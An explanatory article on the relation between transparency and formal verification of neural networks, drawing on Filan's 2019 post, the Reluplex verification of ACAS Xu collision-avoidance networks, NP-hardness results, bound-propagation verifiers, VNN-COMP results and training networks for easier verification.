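# Does Making AI Systems Transparent Make Them Formally Verifiable?

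## What verification and transparency are, and how they might depend on each other

Formal verification means proving that a system has a stated property on every input in a stated range, using a program or an argument that a program can check. Transparency is the degree to which people can learn how a system works from what its makers or investigators show them. Both are long-standing concerns in software engineering, and both are now also fields of research on neural networks, which nobody programs by hand and which are hard to read. Some people who work on AI safety hope that progress in one field will help the other, since people who understood what goes on inside a network might be able to prove things about it.

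Verification is easiest to illustrate with ordinary software, such as a function that sorts a list of numbers. An engineer first writes a specification, which states that for every list, the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. The engineer then uses a proof tool to show that the code meets the specification for every possible list. Testing can't do this because there are infinitely many lists. The proof covers only what the specification states, so an engineer who required only ascending order could get a valid proof for a function that discards its input and returns an empty list. *Formal Verification, Casually Explained* (2018) jokes that either a deity declares the software correct, or people list what they want from it and use logic to prove that it does those things.

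The standard example of transparency is published source code. A program usually reaches its users as machine code, which consists of numeric instructions that a processor can execute but almost nobody can read. When the developers also publish the source code, with its named variables and comments, readers can find out what the program does with a password or how much memory it needs, and they don't have to choose these questions in advance.

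"Verification" has another meaning in AI governance, closer to its use in arms control. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes two tasks. In the computer scientist's task, developers examine a system they fully control. In the other, an outside checker assesses whether another party has complied with the rules, when that party runs the system and only signals that it has complied. The outside checker faces all the developer's technical difficulties, plus the problem of trust. The argument about proof and understanding concerns the computer scientist's task.

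### Networks, verifiers and counterexamples

A neural network is a long arithmetical formula. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. A common one is the ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. The results go to the next layer, which repeats the process. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on many examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Since no person chooses the weights, a trained network has nothing that corresponds to commented source code. A company that publishes the weights therefore gives people the entire network but tells them very little about how it works.

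A transformer is the kind of network that most language models use. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through two types of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and the network computes from the text how much to move. The other layers process each position separately, much as an ordinary network would. At the end, the transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token.

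Transparency research on neural networks tries to recover some of what source code would have provided. One technique finds or generates the images that most strongly activate a single unit of an image classifier, so that people can see what the unit responds to. Mechanistic interpretability goes further and tries to reverse engineer a trained network into parts and algorithms that a person can follow. Researchers, including its founders, disagree about how far it can go. Robert Wiblin interviewed one founder, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and reports that Nanda no longer sees a path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. This does not rule out partial understanding, and most arguments about transparency are about how much understanding a given purpose needs.

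The usual example of a property to verify is local robustness. For an image x and a small number ε, the specification requires the network to give the same label to x and to every image whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε. These images form the domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers. A counterexample is an input in the domain for which the property fails. For local robustness, researchers call this an adversarial example, an image that looks unchanged to a person but that the network labels differently.

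A very small network is enough to show what a verifier does. It has one input x and two ReLUs, and its output is

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Suppose the domain is every x from 0 to 2, and the specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5. A quick verifier might track only the range of each part. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2, and ReLU(x − 1) lies between 0 and 1, so their difference cannot exceed 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, so the verifier returns "unknown". The verifier is sound, meaning it never reports a false property as proved. It is also incomplete, because it cannot prove this property even though the property holds.

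A more thorough verifier splits the problem into cases. ReLU(x) passes its input unchanged throughout the domain, but ReLU(x − 1) is unstable because its input is negative when x is below 1 and positive when x is above 1. Below 1, the unstable unit outputs zero, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1. Above 1, f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The limit of 1.5 holds in both cases, which completes the proof. A verifier that keeps splitting in this way and solves each case exactly is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it finds either a proof or a counterexample for every question of the kind it accepts. If the specification had set the limit at 0.9, this verifier would have returned x = 1 as a counterexample, since the output there is 1.

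Splitting the problem into cases can take too much computation, because each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases. With 300 of them, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Practical verifiers handle many cases together and rarely come near that number, but they are not guaranteed to avoid it. Transformers are even harder to verify, because attention uses exponentials and multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so splitting at the ReLUs no longer leaves linear pieces. Testing every input is also impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens.

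Soundness concerns only the network as the verifier represents it. If the verifier uses exact real numbers but the deployed network rounds its arithmetic, the proof does not cover the rounding errors.

### Filan's argument that the two are "sort of the same"

Daniel Filan, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), published a short post called *Verification and Transparency* on his website and the forum LessWrong on August 8, 2019. He wrote at the top that he had thought about the topic in general for a while and had recently given it half an hour of somewhat focused attention. The post contains no experiments or theorems. It is useful because Filan explains plainly what verification and transparency have in common, and commenters raise most of the difficulties.

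Filan argues that, except when people simply enjoy seeing how something works, the purpose of transparency is to help some audience learn about the system in a way that necessarily connects what they learn to the facts about it. Someone who has learned something in this way has verified a property of the system. Transparency tools and verification tools therefore serve the same purpose, and Filan asks why they nevertheless look so different.

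Filan distinguishes the two kinds of tool by who asks the questions, and when. With a verification tool, the user states a proposition in advance and the tool tries to prove or disprove it. A transparency tool supplies an object (Filan's word is "artefact") that makes many propositions easier to prove or disprove, including ones that nobody had in mind when the object was made. People look at the object, form a small conjecture, check it, and use the result to form another. They alternate between specifying and proving, whereas a verifier needs the whole specification at the start.

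Filan gives two examples of things that provide both verification and transparency. The first is a mathematics textbook, which consists of proved propositions. Readers who study the theorems and the structure of the proofs get a sense of the objects they describe. The second is type signatures. In many programming languages, the programmer declares what kind of input a function accepts and what kind of output it returns, for instance that it takes a piece of text and returns a whole number. The compiler uses the declaration to prove that certain errors cannot occur, and a person reading the program uses it to see what the function is for.

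The argument is weak where it requires a necessary connection between what people learn and the facts. Source code can provide that connection. Filan wrote in the comments that sharing a program's source code verifies that this code compiles into the program people are running. Sharing alone does not verify this, because somebody has to compile the source and compare the result with the distributed program, but anyone with the right tools can try. There is no such step for a trained network. Researchers might report that a unit responds to wheels because they found wheels in the images that activate it most. That finding is about those images, and others may activate the unit too. This is the issue of faithfulness, or how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. A verifier's answer covers every input in the domain, but most explanations of networks come with no comparable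 guarantee. Filan partly concedes the point when he says that the two activities "prove" things "in somewhat different ways", where the quotation marks around "prove" are his own.

### The replies

One comment under the post is a planned summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, presumably by the newsletter's creator, Rohin Shah. In its example of an image classifier, a transparency tool helps people work out why the network predicted that an image was a tennis ball, while a verifier automatically determines whether there is an adversarial example for the image. The comment adds a conclusion that is not in Filan's post: transparency and verification are complementary, since more transparency makes verification easier and stronger verification removes the need for more transparency.

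The summary makes two claims, and they are in tension. The first half describes what economists call complements, goods that make each other more useful, such as printers and ink. The second half describes substitutes, like gas and electric heating, where having more of one means needing less of the other. Both claims could be true, perhaps of different properties or different systems, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. For example, proving a property of a network that nobody understands supports the second claim but not the first.

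Another reader was puzzled, writing that Filan had said transparency and verification were the same thing, yet his examples seemed to show only that transparency enables verification. Filan replied that he had called them only "sort of the same", and that the qualification mattered to him. He also admitted he had left out that verification enables transparency too. Someone who verifies many properties of a system builds up a view of it that other people can use to understand it.

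That seems right for the textbook, whose author chose theorems that fit together, but it is less obvious for a network. Someone with a thousand proofs that a classifier is robust, each around a different image, would know where it is stable but hardly anything about how it distinguishes a dog from an aeroplane. Whether proved properties amount to understanding depends on which properties are proved, and choosing them well may already require some understanding.

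Another comment proposed an intermediate approach. If a system nearly satisfies some compact formal property, a tool could detect this, generate an input that violates the property, and show it to the user. A counterexample usually marks a failed proof, but here it would serve transparency by helping the user decide whether the system is at fault or the property was badly chosen.

### What type systems give up

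The puzzled reader agreed with Filan about the example of type signatures, but added that strict types also have a drawback. A strictly typed programming language gets its guarantees by restricting which programs people can write, and this rules out some correct programs along with the faulty ones.

No type checker can be right about every program. Suppose a perfect checker could determine, for any program, whether it would ever attempt a forbidden operation, such as dividing one piece of text by another. We could then take any program that contains no such operation, add one as its last line, and use the checker to find out whether the original program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this in every case. Designers therefore make type checkers reject some harmless programs rather than accept any that would attempt a forbidden operation. This makes type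 checkers sound but incomplete, like the quick verifier that could not get its bound below 2.

The reader's example was a program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Such a search can be written because the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality that a computer can test for one whole number after another. The program divides text by text only if the search succeeds. If the hypothesis is true, the search runs forever and the program never reaches the bad division, but the type checker still rejects it. Nobody knew in 2019 whether the hypothesis was true. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof of it on November 20, 2026, written in Lean, a language for proofs that a program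 can check. The reader's program is therefore harmless, but the proof of this runs to 17 million lines. An ordinary type checker looks only at the types, so it will go on rejecting the program.

Type annotations thus help both the compiler and people reading the code, but they reduce what the reader called the language's expressiveness. Filan agreed that this tradeoff was important but thought it was often an advantage, since people may want a language that makes certain malformed programs impossible to write. He added that such methods work best when there are good reasons to exclude everything they cannot handle.

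The compiler in this example checks the program using the structure that the annotations record, not anyone's understanding of the program. The same structure happens to help human readers. Compilers for the language ML can work out most types themselves, so a programmer may leave the annotations out. The compiler then still proves that the same errors are absent, but the reader has less information. When a system is both easy to read and easy to check, a third factor may be responsible for both, such as a restriction on how people built it.

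Unlike programs in general, an ordinary feed-forward network contains no loops, so it always finishes. If it uses only ReLUs, the number of cases is also finite, so a verifier for it can be both sound and complete. Turing's obstacle does not arise, but the number of cases makes verification difficult.

### Four claims inside the word "enables"

Anyone who says that transparency enables verification, or that verification can do without transparency, is making at least one of four claims. The claims need different evidence, and researchers have produced cases that test them in areas ranging from aircraft collision avoidance to language models and AI-written mathematics.

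Understanding a network may shorten a proof about it. Somebody who looks at the small network above will soon notice that, for inputs above zero, it returns x capped at 1. Given that description, the limit of 1.5 is obvious without going through cases. This saves little work for two ReLUs but could save an enormous amount for hundreds. However, the proof must now also show that the description is true everywhere in the domain. If that takes as much work as the original proof would have, the understanding has saved nothing. A fair test therefore compares the total work with and without the explanation, including the work of checking the explanation.

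A separate claim is that people must understand a model to state some of the properties they want to verify. A limit on an output is easy to specify from outside the model, but to require that a language model not hide what it knows, somebody first has to say what counts as knowing inside the model. Understanding would then be necessary even if it did not shorten the proof. An explanation can also make it easier to prove a property that people could already state without it.

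People can also build a legible system in place of an opaque one. An engineer could replace the small network with one line of code that returns 1 if x is greater than 1 and returns x otherwise. On the domain from 0 to 2 the behaviour is the same and the proof is immediate, but the proof is about the line of code. If people go on to use that line, the proof covers the system in use, and the remaining question is how much performance they lose by switching. *An Analytic Perspective on AI Alignment*, Filan's later case for mechanistic transparency, suggests that the loss might be small, since networks can often perform well under constraints. If the network stays in use, the line of code is only a surrogate, a simpler object standing in for it. A proof about the surrogate doesn't establish anything about the network until somebody proves that the two agree or bounds how far they can differ.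 Type systems belong with this approach, since they too work by changing what people build.

The last claim, from the second half of the newsletter summary, is that stronger checking makes understanding unnecessary. The patient verifier established the limit of 1.5 by going through cases, and nobody had to notice that the network was capping its input. With strong enough solvers, the programs that decide whether a set of constraints can all be satisfied at once, people might hand over the weights and a specification and never look inside. But whoever writes the specification would have to think of everything that matters before seeing how the system works. This is hard because, in Filan's account of how people use a transparent object, each thing they notice suggests the next question. The sorting function that returned an empty list met its specification, but one look at its code would have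 shown the problem.

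## Aircraft collision avoidance: networks checked without being understood

The best-known verification of neural networks that nobody understood comes from aviation. All large commercial aircraft must carry a system that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. A newer system has a version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, which advises when to turn and how sharply. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used their verifier of the same name to prove several properties of an early ACAS Xu prototype that used neural networks.

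### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The developers of ACAS Xu started with a lookup table that gave the advice for each combination of sensor measurements. The table took up more than two gigabytes, which raised concern that certified aircraft computers might not have enough memory for it. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to replace it. Together, the networks need less than three megabytes.

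Each network takes five measurements: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values. The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has six layers between the measurements and the scores, with a total of 300 ReLUs.

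Engineers had tested earlier collision avoidance systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that such testing was insufficient for the networks, because the measurements vary continuously and a wrong answer could lie between the tested points. Instead, they wrote down ten properties. Under one of these, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and flying towards one's own, and both are fast. The specification expresses each of these conditions as a limit on one of the five inputs. For example, "almost directly ahead" means an angle between −0.06 and 0.06 radians.

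| Property, in words | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
| Head-on encounter: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
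| Other aircraft ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 3 hours |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Other aircraft sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
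| Other aircraft nearby, previous advice "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| Other aircraft far away, in a narrower range of encounters: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 6 hours |

The runs that gave an answer took about ten days of computing in total. The counterexample in the "weak left" case exposed a real fault, since the network disagreed with the lookup table there. Simulations had already pointed to this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. The 35 counterexamples about the worst score came from the networks' strong bias towards repeating the previous advice. If that advice was to turn, the networks may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft is far away. People learned about this behaviour from the failed proofs and judged it acceptable, so the property needed changing rather than the networks.

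Nobody reverse engineered the networks. Katz and colleagues thought reasoning about large networks by hand was impossible, because their structure "renders them incomprehensible to humans". The networks' bias towards repeating advice is a fact about their behaviour, and nobody had to find the units that produce it.

### How the verifier searches

Reluplex proves a property by searching for a counterexample and showing that none exists. For the head-on encounter, a counterexample would be five measurements within the stated limits for which "clear of conflict" gets the lowest score. Reluplex looks for numbers that satisfy three kinds of constraints: the limits on the inputs, the arithmetic of every layer, and the negated property, which here requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be no higher than any other. If no such numbers exist, the property holds.

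Without the ReLUs, every constraint would be linear, and the long-established simplex method can solve large sets of linear constraints. Reluplex extends this method to handle ReLUs. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU's constraint. It then repairs these violations one at a time. If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases, in each of which that ReLU's constraint is linear.

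Reluplex keeps narrowing each variable's range of possible values as it searches. If a unit's input must be positive throughout its range, the unit is stable and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest. When a variable's lower limit rises above its upper limit, the case is contradictory and the verifier closes it. The search ends when every case is closed, which proves the property, or when some set of numbers satisfies every constraint, which gives a counterexample. Anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it.

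For the head-on encounter, Reluplex needed about 1,200 splits per network, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ cases that 300 ReLUs could produce. Katz and colleagues also tested five existing solvers on eight simpler problems about the networks, allowing four hours per problem. Two solved none, two solved two each, and one solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within two minutes. Part of this advantage came from its special treatment of ReLUs, which uses knowledge about a whole class of networks, not about what any particular network has learned.

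Reluplex has a gap in its soundness because it uses rounded arithmetic, which is much faster than exact arithmetic. It periodically checks how much error has built up and recomputes its equations if there is too much. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee them.

### A proof in two cases, or in one line

A network with only two ReLUs is enough to compare the verifier's route with a person's. Let

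y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1,

and suppose the property to prove is y ≤ 1.5. The verifier looks for an x in the domain for which y is greater than 1.5.

The verifier first bounds the output. Each ReLU receives a value between −1 and 1, so each outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, is at most 2. This bound doesn't rule out a counterexample, which needs y to be greater than 1.5. Both units are unstable, so the verifier splits at x = 0. If x is at least 0, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1. Both cases contradict the assumption that y is greater than 1.5, so the property holds.

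A person who sees that y is |x|, the absolute value of x, can prove in one line that y is at most 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. But they must also check that y is |x|, and the obvious way to do that, taking positive and negative x separately, repeats the verifier's two cases. Understanding the network would start to save work if somebody wanted to prove twenty properties of it, since they would have to check the description only once.

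### Why no verifier can be fast on every network

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a given property is an NP-complete problem. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

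Katz and colleagues argued for this result by turning logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles, known as 3-SAT, ask whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then 1 − x expresses "not x". One ReLU is enough to express "or", because

1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

equals 1 if at least one of a, b and c is 1, and equals 0 if all three are 0. A final unit adds up the results for all the conditions. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes this total equal to the number of conditions, so a fast verifier for all networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

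The inputs of a network can also be fractions, so the construction needs a way to exclude everything except 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that the original version let values in between slip through. They replaced it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. (This is the absolute-value network again, moved sideways and down.) They also showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. An expanded version of the work, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), adds that it stays hard when every unit is a ReLU.

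The difficulty comes from the ReLUs. Once each ReLU is set as active or inactive, the remaining constraints are linear and a computer can solve them quickly. Sälzer and Lange therefore concluded that when the number of ReLUs is bounded, the time needed grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network.

If most computer scientists are right, every complete verifier, including any that finds and uses explanations, will be very slow on some networks. Understanding may still help a great deal with a particular network. A counterexample is short evidence that a property fails, but nobody knows a form of evidence that is always short when a property holds, so some true properties may have only enormous proofs.

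The hardness result is weak evidence of how difficult it is to verify trained networks. It covers the worst case, and its proof uses networks built to encode puzzles rather than trained on data. Most of the ACAS Xu runs finished, though slowly, and later verifiers were much faster.

### Bounds that remember the input

Most of the strongest verifiers now use a method called linear bound propagation. In the absolute-value example, the simple ranges failed because they ignored the fact that both units receive the same x, so the two can't both output 1. Linear bounds keep track of x. If the input z of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1, the output never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Applying this to both units gives

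y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the property follows without any splitting. The program uses the relationship between the two units without identifying the absolute value. In a larger network, it works backwards from the output, replacing each layer in turn with such lines. This leaves a linear expression in the inputs, and its maximum over the domain is easy to compute.

Some bounds also need a line below the ReLU. Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 will do, but some slopes give much tighter bounds than others. Take the earlier example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with x between 0 and 2. The first ReLU outputs x throughout the domain. Putting the line α(x − 1) below the second gives f(x) ≤ x − α(x − 1), which is at most 2 − α over the domain. A slope of 0 gives the loose bound of 2 that simple ranges produced, while a slope of 1 gives the exact maximum of 1.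 The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed jointly by several universities, takes the α in its name from these slopes and searches for good ones by gradient ascent, which is related to the method used to train networks.

In a deep network, the gaps between the ReLUs and their lines add up, so even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose to prove the property. The verifier then uses branch and bound. It splits an unstable unit into its two cases, computes a new bound for each, discards any case whose bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. A graphics processor can handle many cases at once.

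The β lets the verifier use the assumptions it makes in each case. Suppose that in one case it assumes a unit deep in the network has a positive input. This assumption doesn't correspond to a simple range of the network's own inputs, so the linear bounds wouldn't normally reflect it. The verifier therefore adds β times that unit's input to the quantity it is bounding, where β is zero or positive. Within the case, the added amount can't be negative, so an upper limit on the sum is also an upper limit on the original quantity. The verifier then adjusts β to make this limit as low as possible.

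### What verifiers can handle now

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on hardware of equal cost and give it a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each set of problems. α,β-CROWN came first overall, and the table shows how many problems it settled, by proof or counterexample, in some of these sets.

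| Networks | Parameters | Domain | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements | 186 of 186 |
| Logic puzzles written as networks | Up to 35,000 | 2 to 100 inputs between 0 and 1 | 100 of 100 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Boxes in a space of 30 dimensions | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers for 100 types of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Small changes to one image | 129 of 200 |
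| Image classifier for 200 types of object | 3.6 million | Small changes to one image | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 125 of 200 |

Three tools settled every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had failed to settle some of these in 2017. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* is now one step in a tutorial for engineers. Three tools also settled all the logic puzzles, which use the same kind of construction as the hardness proof. An NP-complete problem can thus have many instances that are easy in practice.

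The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The verifier settled every problem for a network with 138 million parameters but only 125 of 200 for transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of this difference comes from the choice of problems, since the transformer set excludes those that a simple method could prove. But the number of unstable units, which depends on the domain as well as the network, also matters, so some researchers train networks to have fewer of them.

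Another set of problems from the competition shows that networks computing the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. A program called Relusplitter rewrites networks, including some from ACAS Xu, so that they give the same outputs but have more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same properties harder to prove. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the problems in this set, and the next best tool settled 35%. Someone who understood the function would know just as much about the rewritten network, but a verifier would still have to handle the extra unstable ReLUs.

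Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies variables together. A verifier has to enclose each product between two flat surfaces, and loose surfaces make every later bound worse. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, developed two families of adjustable surfaces for this purpose. With these they proved robustness in many cases where existing methods had failed, and the surfaces' advantage in computing tight ranges grew with the depth of the network. Larger transformers can also be verified if the input domain is small enough. One competition benchmark contains image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some of them transformers, and three tools settled all 21 of its problems in 2025. But each of these networks has only five inputs, and the properties cover only small ranges of those inputs, a far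 smaller domain than every text a person might type into a language model.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN won again at the most recent competition, in July 2026. Second place went to vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. The competition also introduced a format for specifications that can refer to several networks at once. People can use it to ask whether two networks agree, which they need to know before relying on a surrogate.

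### How far to trust a verdict of "proved"

The competition has also exposed errors in verifiers. One set of problems in 2025 consisted of 50 false properties, with counterexamples that the designers had made hard to find. The verifier NeuralSAT reported 12 of these properties as proved, and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the set.

Rounding also causes trouble here. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another, because the computers rounded differently. They therefore scored the results both strictly and with a tolerance of one in a million. On one set of image problems, the tool NNV came first under strict scoring, with 190 of 200 properties reported as proved, but last under tolerant scoring, with 19 wrong answers. One of the methods NNV's developers use gives only probabilistic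 guarantees. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules so that a counterexample must lie exactly within the domain, but they acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on arithmetic details.

A counterexample is easy to check, but for now, accepting a verdict of "proved" usually means trusting the verifier. Kaulen and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring verifiers to produce certificates, which are records that let a separate program recheck each proof. Certificates would matter even more for a verifier like vibecheck, whose code an AI system wrote. People could then rely on a proof without understanding the network or the verifier, as long as they could trust the much simpler program that checks the certificates.

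### What people had to know

The ACAS Xu proofs needed full access to the weights, since the verifier turns every weight into part of a constraint. SobolBox, another entrant in 2025, instead treats the network as a black box, trying many inputs and looking for the most extreme outputs. This can find counterexamples but can't prove that there are none, and its developer describes its positive verdicts as unsound. Under the tolerant scoring, the organisers counted 437 wrong or unsupported answers from it.

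To check the networks, people had to understand the task but not the networks themselves. Engineers knew what good advice looks like when two aircraft approach head-on, and they had a lookup table to compare the networks with. They could also express this knowledge in terms of the inputs, because distance, angle and speed mean the same thing to an engineer as in the specification. For properties like these, the case is strong evidence that good enough checking makes understanding a network unnecessary. It can't show whether understanding would have shortened the proofs, because Katz and colleagues had no explanation of the networks to compare with. Other researchers have since applied verifiers to circuits, where there is an explanation to check.

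The proofs show that a network gives certain advice in certain situations, but not that an aircraft following the advice will avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision also depends on how both aircraft move afterwards and what the networks advise next. To address this, Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier research on safe regions of flight.

Images have no equivalent of distance or speed, because a single pixel value means almost nothing. Researchers instead check local robustness, which means that small changes to a given image don't change the network's answer. They can specify this property without defining what makes something a dog, but it covers only images close to the given one. Katz and colleagues also tried a version that covers all inputs, which requires a verifier to compare two copies of the network. They could prove it only for small networks.

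Choosing a domain is even harder for text. One task for the sentence classifiers in the competition is to recognise when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The researchers wanted to specify that a classifier should recognise this question however the user phrases it, so they generated many rewordings of a sentence. They used a language model to turn each rewording into a list of numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. α,β-CROWN could then determine whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

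## Networks trained or built to be easy for a solver

The verifiers in the aircraft case had to take the networks as they were. Researchers can also change a network to make it easier to verify. Some of these methods make proofs far faster though nobody tried to make the networks easier to understand, so the speedups don't show that transparency helps verification.

### Training away the unstable ReLUs

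Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, trained image classifiers to be robust and also easy to prove robust. They mainly tried to reduce the number of unstable ReLUs. Each one can double the number of cases a verifier must check, so k of them produce at most 2ᵏ cases. Reducing k from 20 to 5 would lower that limit from 1,048,576 cases to 32.

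The saving is usually smaller than this factor of 32,768, because many combinations can't occur. Suppose 20 ReLUs in one layer all depend on a single number x. Each switches at one value of x, so they divide the number line into at most 21 pieces, and at most 21 of the million combinations can occur. With more inputs, more of the combinations can occur.

To reduce the number of unstable ReLUs, Xiao and colleagues added a penalty to the training. For each ReLU, the training program estimates the lowest value l and the highest value u that its input can take when the image changes slightly. The penalty is

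−tanh(1 + u·l),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. If the input lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU is stable, u·l is 3, and the penalty is close to −1. If the input lies between −2 and 2, u·l is −4, and the penalty is close to 1. Training lowers the penalty along with the classifier's errors, which pushes each range to one side of zero. A plain count of unstable ReLUs wouldn't work, because a tiny change to a weight usually leaves the count the same and so gives the training program no direction to move in.

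Much of the improvement came before this penalty was added, from making the weights sparse (mostly zero). The verifier turns the network into equations, and each zero weight removes a term. The table shows results for images of handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to a tenth of the range from black to white. Each row adds one step to the row above.

| Training | Accuracy | Images with a proof of robustness | Average solving time |
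|---|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 seconds |
| Penalty on the total size of the weights | 99.00% | 82% | 22 seconds |
| Setting tiny weights to zero | 98.99% | 89% | 12 seconds |
| Removing ReLUs that rarely switch | 98.94% | 92% | 6.4 seconds |
| Penalty on unstable ReLUs | 98.68% | 94% | 0.5 seconds |

The first row covers only 100 images, and the verifier had an hour for each. It had two minutes per image for the other rows. The last step made verification 4 to 13 times faster, depending on the size of the pixel change. A stronger penalty cut the number of unstable ReLUs by 84% compared with no penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but it lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

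On these digits, the share of images that withstood a strong attack stayed at 95% when the researchers added the last penalty. The network was about as robust as before, but the verifier could now prove it for more images. The results were worse for small colour photographs. For the larger of two permitted changes, the penalty raised the share of photographs with a proof from 7% to 20%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 51% to 40% and the share that withstood the attack from 31% to 27%.

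Xiao and colleagues didn't test whether people found the new networks easier to follow. Sparse weights probably help, since they leave fewer connections to trace. Stable ReLUs probably help less, because a unit that is stable around one image may be unstable around another.

### Replacing arithmetic with logic gates

Kresse, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification*, used networks that contain no multiplication. Each unit is a logic gate, which takes two true-or-false values and returns one. There are 16 possible gates, including AND, OR and XOR (true if exactly one input is true). The connections between gates are random and fixed, so training only chooses which gate each unit uses. Because training works in small steps and a unit can't change gradually from AND to OR, each unit computes a weighted mixture of all 16 gates during training and becomes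 a single gate afterwards.

The inputs also have to be true or false, so a person's age becomes a series of answers, such as whether they are over 20, over 30 and over 40. Each gate in the last layer belongs to a class, and the network predicts the class with the most true gates. That class's share of all the true gates in the layer is the network's confidence.

This makes it simple to hand the network to a SAT solver, a program for the same kind of true-or-false puzzle that appears in the hardness proof for ReLU networks. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output c, three conditions are enough:

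- c is false, or a is true
- c is false, or b is true
- c is true, or a is false, or b is false.

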